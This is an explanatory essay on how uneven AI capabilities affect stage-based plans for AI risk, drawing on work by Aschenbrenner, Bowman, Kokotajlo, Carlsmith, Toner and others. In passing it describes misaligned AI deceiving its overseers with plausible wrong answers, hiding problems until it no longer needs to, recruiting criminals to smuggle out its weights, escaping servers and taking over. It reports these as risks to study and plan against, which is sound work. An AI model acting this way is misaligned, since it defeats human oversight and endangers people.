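# Uneven AI capabilities and stage models of AI risk

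## What a stage model of AI risk says, and what uneven capabilities do to it

A stage model of AI risk divides the transition to advanced AI into ordered periods, each with a capability level, a dominant risk and a recommended division of effort. Its appeal is that governments, AI companies and research funders, which have limited staff and money, can use it to schedule their work. They can work mainly on one problem now and move to another when AI systems reach the next level.

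A hypothetical plan with three periods illustrates the structure. In the first, AI systems are capable assistants, and most effort goes into research and preparation. In the second, they match human experts, so criminals and terrorists can use that expertise, and preventing misuse takes the largest share of the effort. In the third, AI systems improve other AI systems with little human help, and the effort shifts to keeping them under control and preventing any small group from using them to rule.

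Such a plan rests on three assumptions. The order assumption is that dangerous capabilities arrive together, or in one sequence that planners know in advance. The level assumption is that each risk depends on the overall level of AI ability, so anyone who knows the level knows which dangers are present. The weight assumption is that risk weights, meaning the share of effort or priority each risk gets, stay the same within a stage and change at its boundary.

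A chart in *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows the level assumption as a single line of rising computing power. Labels at the side compare GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. A label further up, with a question mark, marks the level of an automated AI researcher. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, treats the chart as the clearest example of expecting today's unevenness to disappear.

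### Four capabilities and three types of risk

The dispute over stage models turns mostly on four capabilities.

- Biology uplift is help with making or spreading dangerous organisms, where uplift means the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what the person could do without it. An amateur might get a stubborn virus culture to grow by following a chatbot's advice.
- Cyber offence is the ability to break into computer systems: an AI system finds an unreported flaw in a hospital's software and writes the code that exploits it.
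- Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, as when one system argues with a million voters at once and fits its case to each of them.
- Automated AI research is AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems, with little or no human labour. A system designs, runs and interprets the experiments that produce its successor.

The literature classifies the harms AI could cause differently from its capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because the defences differ accordingly. Misuse is harm by people using AI, and the paper gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm by AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives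 its human overseers confident answers that stand up to scrutiny, although the system has the information to tell that the answers are wrong. The scheme also includes honest mistakes by AI systems and structural risks, which arise between many actors when no single one is at fault.

Power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control through AI, should be treated as a separate risk. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. For example, a head of state might staff government offices with AI systems loyal only to him.

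These types overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned system could recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. A capability can also belong to more than one type. Cyber offence is useful to a thief and to an AI system escaping its developer's servers. Forethought also lists it, along with weapons development and strategic planning, among the domains critical for seizing power. A planner who writes about "the misuse stage" is therefore grouping several capabilities together.

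### The jagged frontier

An AI system is jagged when it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem equally hard to people. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues named this pattern in September 2023 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, after running a randomised trial with highly skilled workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, using AI improved workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, but lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside them. The workers could not easily tell the two kinds of task apart because some of the AI's wrong answers looked credible.

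The phrase spread further in July 2024, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence". His example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before. O'Toole (2026) traced the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

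The examples change quickly. In 2024, the standard examples of AI failure were counting letters and comparing decimals. By December 2025, Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, in One Useful Thing, listed superhuman medical diagnosis and very hard mathematics as strengths, and simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as weaknesses. More recently, The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* contrasted complex programming tasks that AI models finish in hours with basic everyday questions that they get wrong. Karpathy comments in that article that many people who laugh at the silly mistakes have tried only a free or outdated model. Part of the apparent unevenness therefore comes from comparing models of different quality.

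Measurement helps separate real unevenness from anecdotes. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model on each task by how many human standard deviations it is above or below the human average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those scores across tasks, so a model that beats people by the same margin on every task has an index of zero. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual reasoning puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91.

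These figures come from only two tests, so they illustrate a method but settle little about AI in general. The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics score compares the model with experts and the puzzle score does not. Still, the weak skill improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in a single model generation and the strong one by 0.3, which suggests that a system's current strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to what they will be a year later.

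This pattern is disorienting because people's abilities are less uneven. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but not in AI. A person who can design a computer virus can usually also follow a textbook on biological viruses, but a planner has to check whether an AI system that can do the first can also do the second.

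### Notation: capability, threshold, crossing time, spread

A little notation makes the disagreement precise. Let *d* stand for a domain: bio, cyber, persuasion or research.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c(d, t) | capability | the best ability of any AI system in domain d at time t |
| θ(d) | capability threshold | the level of ability in d beyond which a given harm becomes materially more likely or severe |
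| T(d) | crossing time | the earliest date at which c(d, t) reaches θ(d) |
| S | spread | the latest of the four crossing times minus the earliest |

If the four crossings fell in January, April, June and December of one year, they would span eleven months. Whether that is long depends on how quickly the planner can act. A funder that needs a year to hire people and redirect grants could treat the four dates as one, but a security team that can change its work in a week would have to treat them separately.

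Thresholds need observable markers, or nobody can tell when a system has crossed them. For misuse, Shah and colleagues describe the usual procedure as defining the capability at which serious harm could occur, then mapping it to a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. For research, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a different kind of marker in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They argue that planners should revise any scenario built on long timelines if AI systems come to automate more than 50 percent of AI research.

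The jaggedness index measures how uneven one model's capabilities are at one moment, relative to humans, while the spread measures the time between the first and last crossings of the danger thresholds. An AI that is equally good at everything always has an index of zero. If its level rises by one unit a year and the four thresholds sit at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, it still crosses them a year apart, so the spread is three years. A stage model handles this case easily, because the heights of the thresholds determine the order in which they are crossed.

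A stage model can also cope with a good deal of jaggedness. Suppose that the overall level of capability is g(t), and that capability in each domain rises with g along its own curve, steep for cyber, say, and shallow for biology. If planners know the curves, they can find the value of g at which each of the four thresholds is crossed, and sorting those values gives the order of arrival. This works however uneven the curves are, provided that they stay the same from one system to the next.

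Unevenness is therefore a problem for stage models when nobody can predict it, and there are reasons to expect some unevenness of this kind. François Chollet, who devised the visual puzzles in the Gemini example, told The Irish Times (*How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, 2026) that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. Companies now add skills through reinforcement learning, in which a system works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to right answers. Training a system this way on mathematics may not improve it much at biology. Mollick adds that companies work on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. The order in which capabilities arrive then depends partly on commercial decisions, which no capability curve includes. The Gemini figures don't show whether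 the unevenness is predictable, since a fixed pair of curves could also produce them.

### Counting the possibilities

At any time, each of the four thresholds either has been crossed or hasn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. A plan that assumes one fixed order covers only five of them (none crossed, the first, the first two, the first three, and all four) and leaves out the other eleven.

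The four thresholds can be crossed in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Every order starts with none crossed and ends with all four crossed. In between, there are four possible combinations with one threshold crossed, six with two and four with three. Each combination with one crossing occurs in six of the 24 orders, and each with two occurs in four. These figures leave out ties, but a single new model can cross the thresholds in two domains on the same day. Allowing ties raises the number of orders to 75.

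Most of the 24 orders may be very unlikely, and counting them does not show how probable each one is. But a planner who has prepared for one order and meets another may face a situation that the plan does not cover.

If AI systems have crossed the cyber threshold but not the biology one, T(cyber) has passed and T(bio) has not. Twelve of the 24 orders remain possible, because half put cyber before biology. The persuasion and research thresholds may each have been crossed or not, which leaves four combinations.

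In the invented plan, a misuse stage begins when the overall level g reaches some value G, and cyber attacks and engineered pandemics both become dangers at that point. The cyber crossing implies that g is at least G, but the absence of a biology crossing implies that g is below G. No number satisfies both conditions, so the level assumption fails, and so does the version of the order assumption in which the two capabilities arrive together.

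If the plan had placed cyber at a lower level than biology, this situation would be an expected step, and all three assumptions would hold. If it had placed biology lower, the order assumption would fail outright. The observation therefore counts against some stage models but not others. A planner can always redraw the stages afterwards with cyber first, but a schedule that has to be corrected after each surprise is no help in planning ahead.

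Uneven capabilities also weaken the weight assumption. Suppose the plan gives cyber and biology 10 percent of effort each before level G and 30 percent each after it, but cyber reaches its danger threshold before biology does. A planner who keeps the old weights devotes only 10 percent to a cyber danger that already exists. One who adopts the new weights devotes 30 percent to biology before it reaches its threshold. That may be sensible, because defences against a pandemic take time to build, but the plan's stated reason for the increase does not yet apply. Neither set of weights gives the division that seems appropriate, which is more than 10 percent for cyber and at least 10 but less than 30 percent for biology.

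Measuring a model's overall level more carefully would leave the plan's problem in place. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick said he did not know whether two leading models of that spring counted as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability), and called them "Jagged AGI" instead. Even an agreed average would hide differences that matter for safety. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is unusually persuasive but factually unreliable, and another that is strong in cyber offence and easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The two could have the same average score but need quite different precautions.

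When thresholds are crossed at different dates, the risk regimes, meaning the periods during which particular dangers are live, start separately and can overlap. Strategists hold four positions on how to respond. Some would keep the stages because they expect the crossings to cluster closely enough, or follow a stable enough rough order, for a common schedule to be useful despite its errors. Others would track the order of many transitions, as Toner's interest in sequence and time gaps suggests, and revise plans as each capability arrives. A third group would give each danger its own trigger and response, so that nobody has to say which stage the world is in. A fourth would divide effort among the risks according to how likely and severe the harm would be and how much the effort would reduce it.

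## The case for stages

People who plan by stages generally know that AI capabilities are uneven. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects them to be "somewhat spikey". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, warns that his three-stage plan in *The Checklist* (2024) assumes risk and capability rise together. Both authors still use stages. The models below differ, but each puts an important boundary near the point where AI systems can do AI research, because progress beyond it might no longer depend on how fast people work.

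### Aschenbrenner's rising line

The height of Aschenbrenner's line represents effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, he estimates that each factor was growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. He estimated that GPT-4 had between 30,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, and he expected a further increase of about 100,000 times by the end of 2027. An increase of roughly that size had taken the models from what he considered the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler, so he thought another could take them to the level of an expert researcher.

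He concedes that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributes most of its weaknesses to "hobbling". The model had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer and had to answer without stopping to think. On this view, the underlying ability is mostly present, and companies can release it by adding tools and training. This supports the level assumption because it treats the gaps as temporary faults in the product.

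The stages are chatbots, then agents that work like a remote employee, then automated AI researchers, then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. The last two could be very close together. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's second chapter, describes a scenario in which automated researchers equivalent to 100 million human ones make a decade of progress in training methods in a year or less.

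At the last boundary, AI systems become harder for people to supervise. Today's systems learn from human raters who mark good and bad behaviour, which works while the raters can judge the output. They could not judge a million lines of code in a language that the AI had invented. Failures would also do far more damage by then, as Aschenbrenner points out, because armies would be relying on these systems. Even at this stage, he worries more about general upheaval than misalignment, including new weapons of mass destruction and destructive wars. He adds that superintelligence might let authoritarian rulers dominate for billions of years.

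### AI 2027 and Kokotajlo's ranking

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which outperforms the best human engineers at the programming in AI research. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which outperforms the best people at all of AI research. The third, a superintelligent AI researcher, is far better at AI research than any person, and the fourth, superintelligence, is also far better than any person at nearly everything else.

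Three of the four milestones are defined by ability at a single job, so uneven capabilities disrupt this sequence less than they would a scale of general ability. A system that can do all of AI research can by definition do the programming, even if it is weak at biology or persuasion. Only the step to superintelligence requires the system to catch up in other domains.

The milestones alone do not tell anyone how to divide effort. Kokotajlo came closer to that in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long podcast interview, where he ranked the five problems that worry him most about building superintelligence:

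1. Loss of control. AI systems will do research that people cannot follow, using methods that other AI systems invented weeks earlier. He thinks they are more likely than not to turn on people if the present race continues.
2. Concentration of power. Between one and three companies could take over most of the world's work while choosing their systems' values behind closed doors.
3. A third world war. A nuclear power that expects a rival to gain superintelligence might attack while its weapons still deter anyone.
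4. Jobs. People whose labour nobody needs lose political influence along with their income.
5. Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. Defenders will usually have more money and better AI, although biological weapons may be an exception, since one good pathogen might be impossible to contain.

This one list covers every milestone on the way to superintelligence, and its ranking differs greatly from the order in which the dangers arrive. Criminals are already misusing cyber models, according to Kokotajlo, and chatbots could tilt an election in 2028, while AI systems able to win a civil war need robot armies that do not exist yet. The danger at the bottom of his list is among the first to arrive. His milestones therefore mark when the situation changes, and his weights reflect a separate judgement of how bad each outcome would be and how well people could defend against it.

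### Bowman's three periods

Bowman wrote his plan for Anthropic, where he led a safety research group, or any company in a similar position. The plan's central boundary is transformative AI, a system that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research.

Humans do most of their work before that boundary, in a period called "Preparation". The company has to find training methods that keep the first transformative systems aligned, and build external safeguards that would work even if a system were trying to do harm. It also has to protect the weights from theft. Much of this has to start early. For example, tests for each level of danger need many rounds of improvement, so Bowman wants them ready one level ahead.

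In the second period, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI greatly speeds up both safety and capabilities research, and people can still roughly follow what it does. Some remaining misalignment is tolerable because nobody yet trusts the systems with the highest-stakes decisions, and people would probably catch bad behaviour before it caused a catastrophe. The period might end abruptly if the research starts to accelerate itself. In the third period, "Life after TAI", systems act too fast for people to keep up, and in ways they struggle to understand. A company that has not solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a serious error.

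Bowman divides the work into periods, but he does not name a dominant risk for either of the two earlier ones. He calls it a recurring open question how much of the danger before broadly superhuman AI comes from direct misuse, misalignment, or indirect help with research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. He also takes his list of goals more seriously than its division into periods, so if capabilities arrived in an unexpected order, the periods would need more revision than the goals.

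### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a stage with a definite beginning and end. His "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve the world's means of handling AI risk but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. People would use this period to get as much safety work as possible out of the systems. Carlsmith is not sure that they will manage to benefit from it, especially for long.

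In the notation of crossing times, the stage begins at T(help), when AI becomes useful enough for safety research, and ends at T(takeover), when it becomes able to take over. Its length is

W = T(takeover) − T(help).

If a single number described capability, the length of the window would be easy to calculate. For example, if AI could help at level 10 and take over at level 14, and it gained two levels a year, the window would last (14 − 10) / 2 = 2 years. There would be a window whenever takeover required a higher level than help. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* calls the single number an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and adds that an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability.

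The result changes if the two thresholds depend on different skills. Suppose safety research mainly requires good judgement about whether an argument or experiment is sound, and takeover requires hacking and long-range planning. The months in this table are invented and are counted from an arbitrary start.

| Case | T(help) | T(takeover) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills rise together | month 12 | month 36 | 24 months |
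| Planning lags | month 12 | month 54 | 42 months |
| Research judgement lags | month 30 | month 36 | 6 months |
| Judgement lags; hacking and planning run ahead | month 30 | month 24 | −6 months |

In the last case, systems that can take over arrive six months before systems that can help prevent a takeover. The stage never happens, so any work planned for it has to be done another way.

The cases in which judgement lags are worrying because safety research gets less reliable feedback than capabilities research. Kokotajlo observes that a company can see which capabilities research has worked, because the resulting systems perform better. In safety research, a misaligned system that understands its position may hide the problem until it no longer needs to. Aschenbrenner thinks that having few trustworthy measures could make alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their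 developers intend, harder to automate than capabilities research. If so, capabilities progress may speed up before AI can help with alignment research.

Even when the help arrives on time, the same systems can shorten the window by speeding up capabilities research. In the single-number example, a tenfold acceleration at level 10 reduces two years to about ten weeks. Kokotajlo doubts that even three months of research by expert-level AI would be anywhere near enough to solve alignment. A commenter on *The Checklist* would aim for more than three years between when people can safely hand over the work to AI systems and when competition forces them to build much more capable ones. That interval starts later than Carlsmith's because the systems have to be trustworthy as well as useful.

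People can also lengthen the window. Better computer security and closer monitoring raise the level of ability that a takeover needs. Making AI uneven on purpose does too. Aschenbrenner suggests removing biology and chemistry from a model's training, which would close off some routes to mass harm while leaving its research skills mostly intact. The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team published in 2026 as its recommended course. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to halt in the mid-2030s at systems that match top human experts, and they build superintelligence only in 2040. The length of the stage then depends partly on what governments choose, and a forecast of W that ignores their choices will be wrong.

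### One transition dominates the stakes

A defender of stages can accept that the four dangers will arrive in an awkward order but argue that only one threshold matters much. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. A single atomic bomb could do the damage that hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, but the hydrogen bomb, seven years later, was a thousand times stronger and could destroy a country. If automated AI research leads to a jump of that size, misjudging whether the cyber or persuasion danger comes first is a small mistake.

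This is a good argument for watching automated research closely, but it doesn't follow that the other dangers can wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some challenges will come before there is an aligned superintelligence to solve them. An engineered pandemic in the year before the great transition would still kill people, and it might leave governments less able to manage what follows.

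The argument also doesn't settle how much weight to give each danger. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree about which transition matters most but disagree about its main danger. Kokotajlo puts loss of control first, while Aschenbrenner worries more about war, new weapons and lasting tyranny. A funder who followed Kokotajlo would pay mostly for alignment research, and one who followed Aschenbrenner might put much more into security and diplomacy.

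### General ability carries the rest

Another argument is that the gaps between AI capabilities may shrink. Larger models trained with better methods tend to improve at many things together, and automated researchers could then work on whatever still lags. Kokotajlo argues that if automating politics needs a new kind of AI, people will discover it sooner once AI does the research. Aschenbrenner likewise expects automated engineers to remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else, including robotics. Evidence is needed to settle how much automated research speeds up other fields, but the argument also has a logical limit.

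If AI speeds up research, only the capability thresholds it has not yet crossed arrive sooner. Suppose AI would otherwise cross four thresholds a year apart, and one of them is the ability to do research, which makes progress ten times faster. If AI crosses the research threshold first, it crosses the other three within four months, and a planner might as well treat all four as one event. If it crosses the research threshold last, the four are still spread over three years.

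Aschenbrenner's own account suggests an order that is less helpful to this argument, at least for digital skills. He argues in *Superalignment* that by the time an AI system matches human researchers at the part of the job where it is weakest, it will be superhuman at many other things, such as coding and mathematics. Cyber offence draws heavily on coding, so it may well arrive before automated research does. Robotics and laboratory biology need physical work, so they are more likely to come later and be advanced by automated research. The argument is therefore weakest for the dangers likely to come first.

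AI may also be uneven across the tasks that make up research. Aschenbrenner allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job could be especially hard to automate, leaving people as the bottleneck, though he expects this to cause a delay of only a couple of years. In 2024 he guessed that the full acceleration would come by 2028. In 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

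### Few categories make coordination possible

Even an inaccurate set of stages may be worth having if many people can act on it together. A company that declares a new level can change its security, testing and release rules at once, and outsiders can check whether it has. Bowman sees the safety policy Anthropic had in 2024, which was built on such levels, as a way to organise work inside the company and to set expectations for the industry.

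Bowman proposes a demanding standard called the "LeCun Test", named after an AI scientist known for his scepticism about AI catastrophe. A policy passes if another developer could copy it, put someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it. Simple levels help because they leave a sceptic fewer judgements to make. Bowman also warns that too much detail early on can commit a company to burdensome busywork on the wrong problems.

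International agreements need simplicity even more. In *Plan A*, countries halt at a common level: AI that is as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. Negotiators could explain that limit to a president in one sentence, but it is harder to apply to a system with uneven skills. If countries wait until the system's weakest skill reaches expert level, its stronger skills will already be past that level, perhaps far past it in hacking. If they halt when any one skill reaches expert level, they will stop years too early for those who want the economic benefits.

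Negotiators could set separate limits for the most dangerous skills, and a sceptic can follow a list of clear tests as easily as a single level. The argument from coordination therefore supports keeping the rules few and easy to check. It supports stages only where a single trigger must set off the whole response at once, as with a halt to all frontier training.

### The bet on fast, neglected scenarios

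One can also argue for planning around stages without thinking they are likely. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, sets out this argument before rejecting it. The argument concerns one possible path, the "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. On that path, planners can ignore most other transitions, because they happen after superintelligence or hardly happen at all. Forethought thinks the strongest argument for concentrating on this path rests on some combination of two beliefs.

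Forethought uses "rapid AGI" for the belief that progress will be too fast or too abrupt for less advanced AI to develop, spread and change society first. It responds that today's systems already seem close to being able to power large changes. Technology also rarely advances in big jumps, so systems short of AGI should be capable enough to matter. And although people can be slow to adopt a new tool, they sometimes take it up very quickly once it is good enough.

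A defender of stages can answer without claiming that any big technical jump will happen. Aschenbrenner argues that intermediate systems are awkward to use because firms have to rebuild their working methods around them, whereas a system that works like a remote employee can start right away. Firms might still be adapting to the intermediate systems when the new ones arrive. Developers may also automate jobs in an order that favours the fast path. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to leave those until last.

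His expectations fit the "silent" part of the story poorly, though. In the *Plan A* scenario, ordinary work in 2028 looks much as it does now, but AI is the main issue in that year's American presidential election. He thinks events will probably move a bit faster than in the scenario. His view is consistent with a weaker version of rapid AGI, in which institutions have changed little by the time AI research is automated, but voters and politicians are paying close attention.

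That weaker form makes the other belief, leverage, harder to defend. Leverage is the belief that people working on AI risk today are especially well placed to help if the silent path is the real one, because the stakes would be extremely high, few others would be working on the problem, and the world would look enough like the present for plans to remain valid. But if AI is an issue that decides elections, many other people care about it, so a planner cannot count on much neglect. A planner could still make the narrower claim that safety research might be neglected while the public argues about jobs.

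Forethought grants that work on the silent path would have outsized influence because it would be neglected. It objects that other paths offer extra leverage too, and that in practice people often do not seem well positioned to help on the silent one. It prefers to focus on early changes partly because later people can deal with later problems, while only people alive now can work on the first ones. A defender can reply that if the silent path is real, the intelligence explosion is the first big change, so the same reasoning favors working on it now. Forethought accepts that, on this path, the job is to make the early superintelligent systems safe and point them in good directions.

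Whether to bet on the silent path then depends on how likely it is and how much the money would achieve there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the silent path has a 20 percent chance and that a given budget would cut the risk of catastrophe on it by three percentage points. Spent on other work, the same budget would cut the risk on every other path by half a point. Betting on the silent path lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, against 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the other work, so the money should go to the less likely path. If the budget would cut the risk on the silent path by only one point, because nobody knows what to do, the overall reduction falls to 0.2 points and the other work is the better choice. This is why a defender most needs to answer Forethought's practical objection.

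The best available answer is Bowman's list of useful work that people can start early. Researchers can build small, deliberately misaligned systems and test whether their safeguards contain them. They can also draft the evidence they would need before releasing a near-human system, and find the gaps years ahead. Some of this work would also be worth doing on slower paths, which makes the bet less risky than it looks. But Bowman says that his company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A ministry or foundation without that access has fewer ways to help on the silent path, so the leverage argument gives it less reason to plan as if the world were on that path.

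## The case for many transitions in different orders

Some strategists expect AI to overtake people in different fields at different dates. They want to know which fields come first, because each change alters the conditions for the next. They doubt that there is a single event to plan around, whereas defenders of stage models focus mainly on one, the automation of AI research.

### Stages within each domain

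Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023) divides the history of each domain into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI systems, although the systems may begin to help. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI systems outperform either working alone, because the two have different strengths. In the AI period, AI systems overtake people, whose contribution becomes negligible or harmful. The post placed alignment research in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. Some domains may skip the cyborg period, and others may never reach the AI period.

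It is often hard to tell which period a domain is in. As a test, a commenter on the post suggests asking how one would divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI.

| Period | Who does best | Best use of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | people | all of it on human labour |
| Cyborg | mixed teams | a split, in which neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold |
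| AI | AI systems | all of it on AI, because moving a dollar to people would make the result worse |

The last row is possible because a human who intervenes may make the team worse. If human advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9 percent of cases, and nobody can reliably pick out the rest, the team does worse by listening to it. The team could always ignore its human member, and another commenter argued that a chess player with an engine can't do worse than the engine, because the player can copy its moves. But a player who only copies adds nothing, and a reply in the thread guesses that spending the same money on computing power would improve the play more.

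The test therefore shows whether people are still worth paying for. Researchers could track this through what trading firms or advertising agencies spend on people and on AI systems over time. The test works less well where people's main contribution is saying what they want. The comment leaves open whether a domain has entered the AI period if AI systems do all the work but still depend on human feedback about the result.

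This scheme keeps the idea of stages but applies them to each domain separately, so a planner who knows that trading is in its cyborg period can't infer which period persuasion is in. Each domain also has two crossing times instead of one, and it may not become dangerous at either. Uplift, by definition, concerns what a person can do with an AI system, so a terrorist with a chatbot is already a human-AI team. A planner who waited for AI to surpass the best virologists would miss the date that matters for misuse. Loss of control is more closely tied to the AI period, when systems don't need human partners.

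Kulveit and Hadshar expect the most important work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, to happen during cyborg periods. Mixed teams of people and AI will be more powerful than people were before and have a better idea of what very advanced systems look like. Companies and governments will probably also make their main deployment decisions then. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. The extra power could equally go into dangerous research or widen inequalities, so a cyborg period is an opportunity only for those who have prepared. Kulveit and Hadshar recommend practising with mixed teams in the parts of each field where automation has gone furthest.

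This argument depends on where one domain ends and another begins, and the post acknowledges that a finer division might be more useful. Mathematics, for example, is hard to treat as a single domain. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative points out that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators took over. Software has since taken over most algebraic manipulation. When he spoke, AI systems were beginning to prove difficult theorems, but he had not seen them invent a new branch of mathematics or show that they could choose which questions were worth asking. Calculation is therefore well into its AI period, while the choice of questions may still be in its human period. AI research could split in the same way, with different crossing times for writing code,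 running experiments and deciding which ideas to pursue.

### Abilities that people expected to arrive together

Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that ten years ago people would have expected an artificial general intelligence to be able to run a café. Ord agrees, and says they would have expected this by the time AI could prove new results at an expert level. He also agrees with Wiblin that people thought these abilities would come together, and that they don't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the episode, lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together as a common mistake.

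Ord attributes the separation to reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check each answer. A café eventually produces a checkable result, its profit, but a model that learned this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Ord sees little explanation of how AI would reach superhuman levels in most work without quick checks.

Some AI researchers once thought chess might be "AI-complete", meaning a problem so hard that a machine able to solve it could do everything else as well. Machines mastered chess, and later Go, without being able to understand English. They then became fluent in English but still could not do many other things. Ord concludes that nobody knows how many such steps remain.

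Ord also separates intelligence from capability, which bears on the claim that automated researchers would quickly close the remaining gaps. He compares AI systems that had improved themselves in a data centre until they were extraordinarily intelligent to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism or law but couldn't run a newspaper or a law firm. Learning to perform at a senior level might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could shorten that time by pooling what they learned, but they couldn't learn from a once-in-a-decade crisis before it happened.

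Ord's argument is stronger as a description of the past than as a forecast. Wiblin suggests that very high skill at well-specified tasks might carry over to messy ones, and Ord accepts that as one of several ways AI could advance quickly. The history shows that people are bad at guessing which abilities go together, so it is risky to assume that abilities will arrive in a fixed order, even if the gaps between them later shrink.

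### Four reasons the gaps could last

Toner shares Ord's point about checkable answers and adds three more reasons to expect lasting unevenness. One is that users can give the system the relevant context as text for some tasks more easily than for others. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but Toner's colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University deals with several clumsy portals and guidance that may be out of date, and she needs to know whom to call when nothing works. Her work isn't extremely demanding intellectually, but little of what she needs to know is written down in one place.

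Another reason is that some settings are hostile. An enemy has every incentive to trick a military AI system, while nobody is trying to trick the AI that scientists use in their own laboratory. The last reason is physical work. Robots can already mix and test some new materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand, finds that they don't quite work, and builds them again. Toner doubts that a system without decades of such tinkering could advise him well over a video call, even though giving advice is in principle a purely mental task.

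Among the four dangerous capabilities, these reasons again put cyber offence early and laboratory biology late. An attack on a computer system also either works or fails, so AI can learn from the result. Persuasion and research each include some tasks that are easier to learn than others. A system can hold a short text conversation and measure whether the other person's opinion changed, but it is much harder to learn how to win the trust of a group of officials over several years. In research, a computer can test code in minutes, but a choice of direction may take years to prove right.

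The obstacles don't hold back harmful and useful applications equally. A bank needs an AI agent that resists nearly every attempt to trick it, whereas a criminal who attacks a thousand firms can profit from a handful of successes. In such cases, uneven capabilities delay the benefits of AI more than the harm, and a society could face serious misuse before ordinary work improves much.

### The end state and the turbulence before it

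A defender of stages could accept all of this and reply that the gaps will close once AI can do AI research. Toner allows that this might be right, and says that lasting unevenness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks. She objects to the habit of skipping to the end, and illustrates this with an example from her chemical engineering degree. When hot fluid rises from one plate in a box and cold fluid sinks from another, the box will predictably end up at an even temperature. Before that, the fluid swirls violently, and patches of intense heat and cold survive until late in the process.

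The order of events in AI development affects who gains power, who feels threatened and who can manage the situation. Those people then influence what companies build next. If AI first enriches a few firms and puts many people out of work, angry voters may decide what happens to AI research. If it first strengthens the security services, they may take control of the research. Either path could lead to superintelligence, but different people would be in charge of it.

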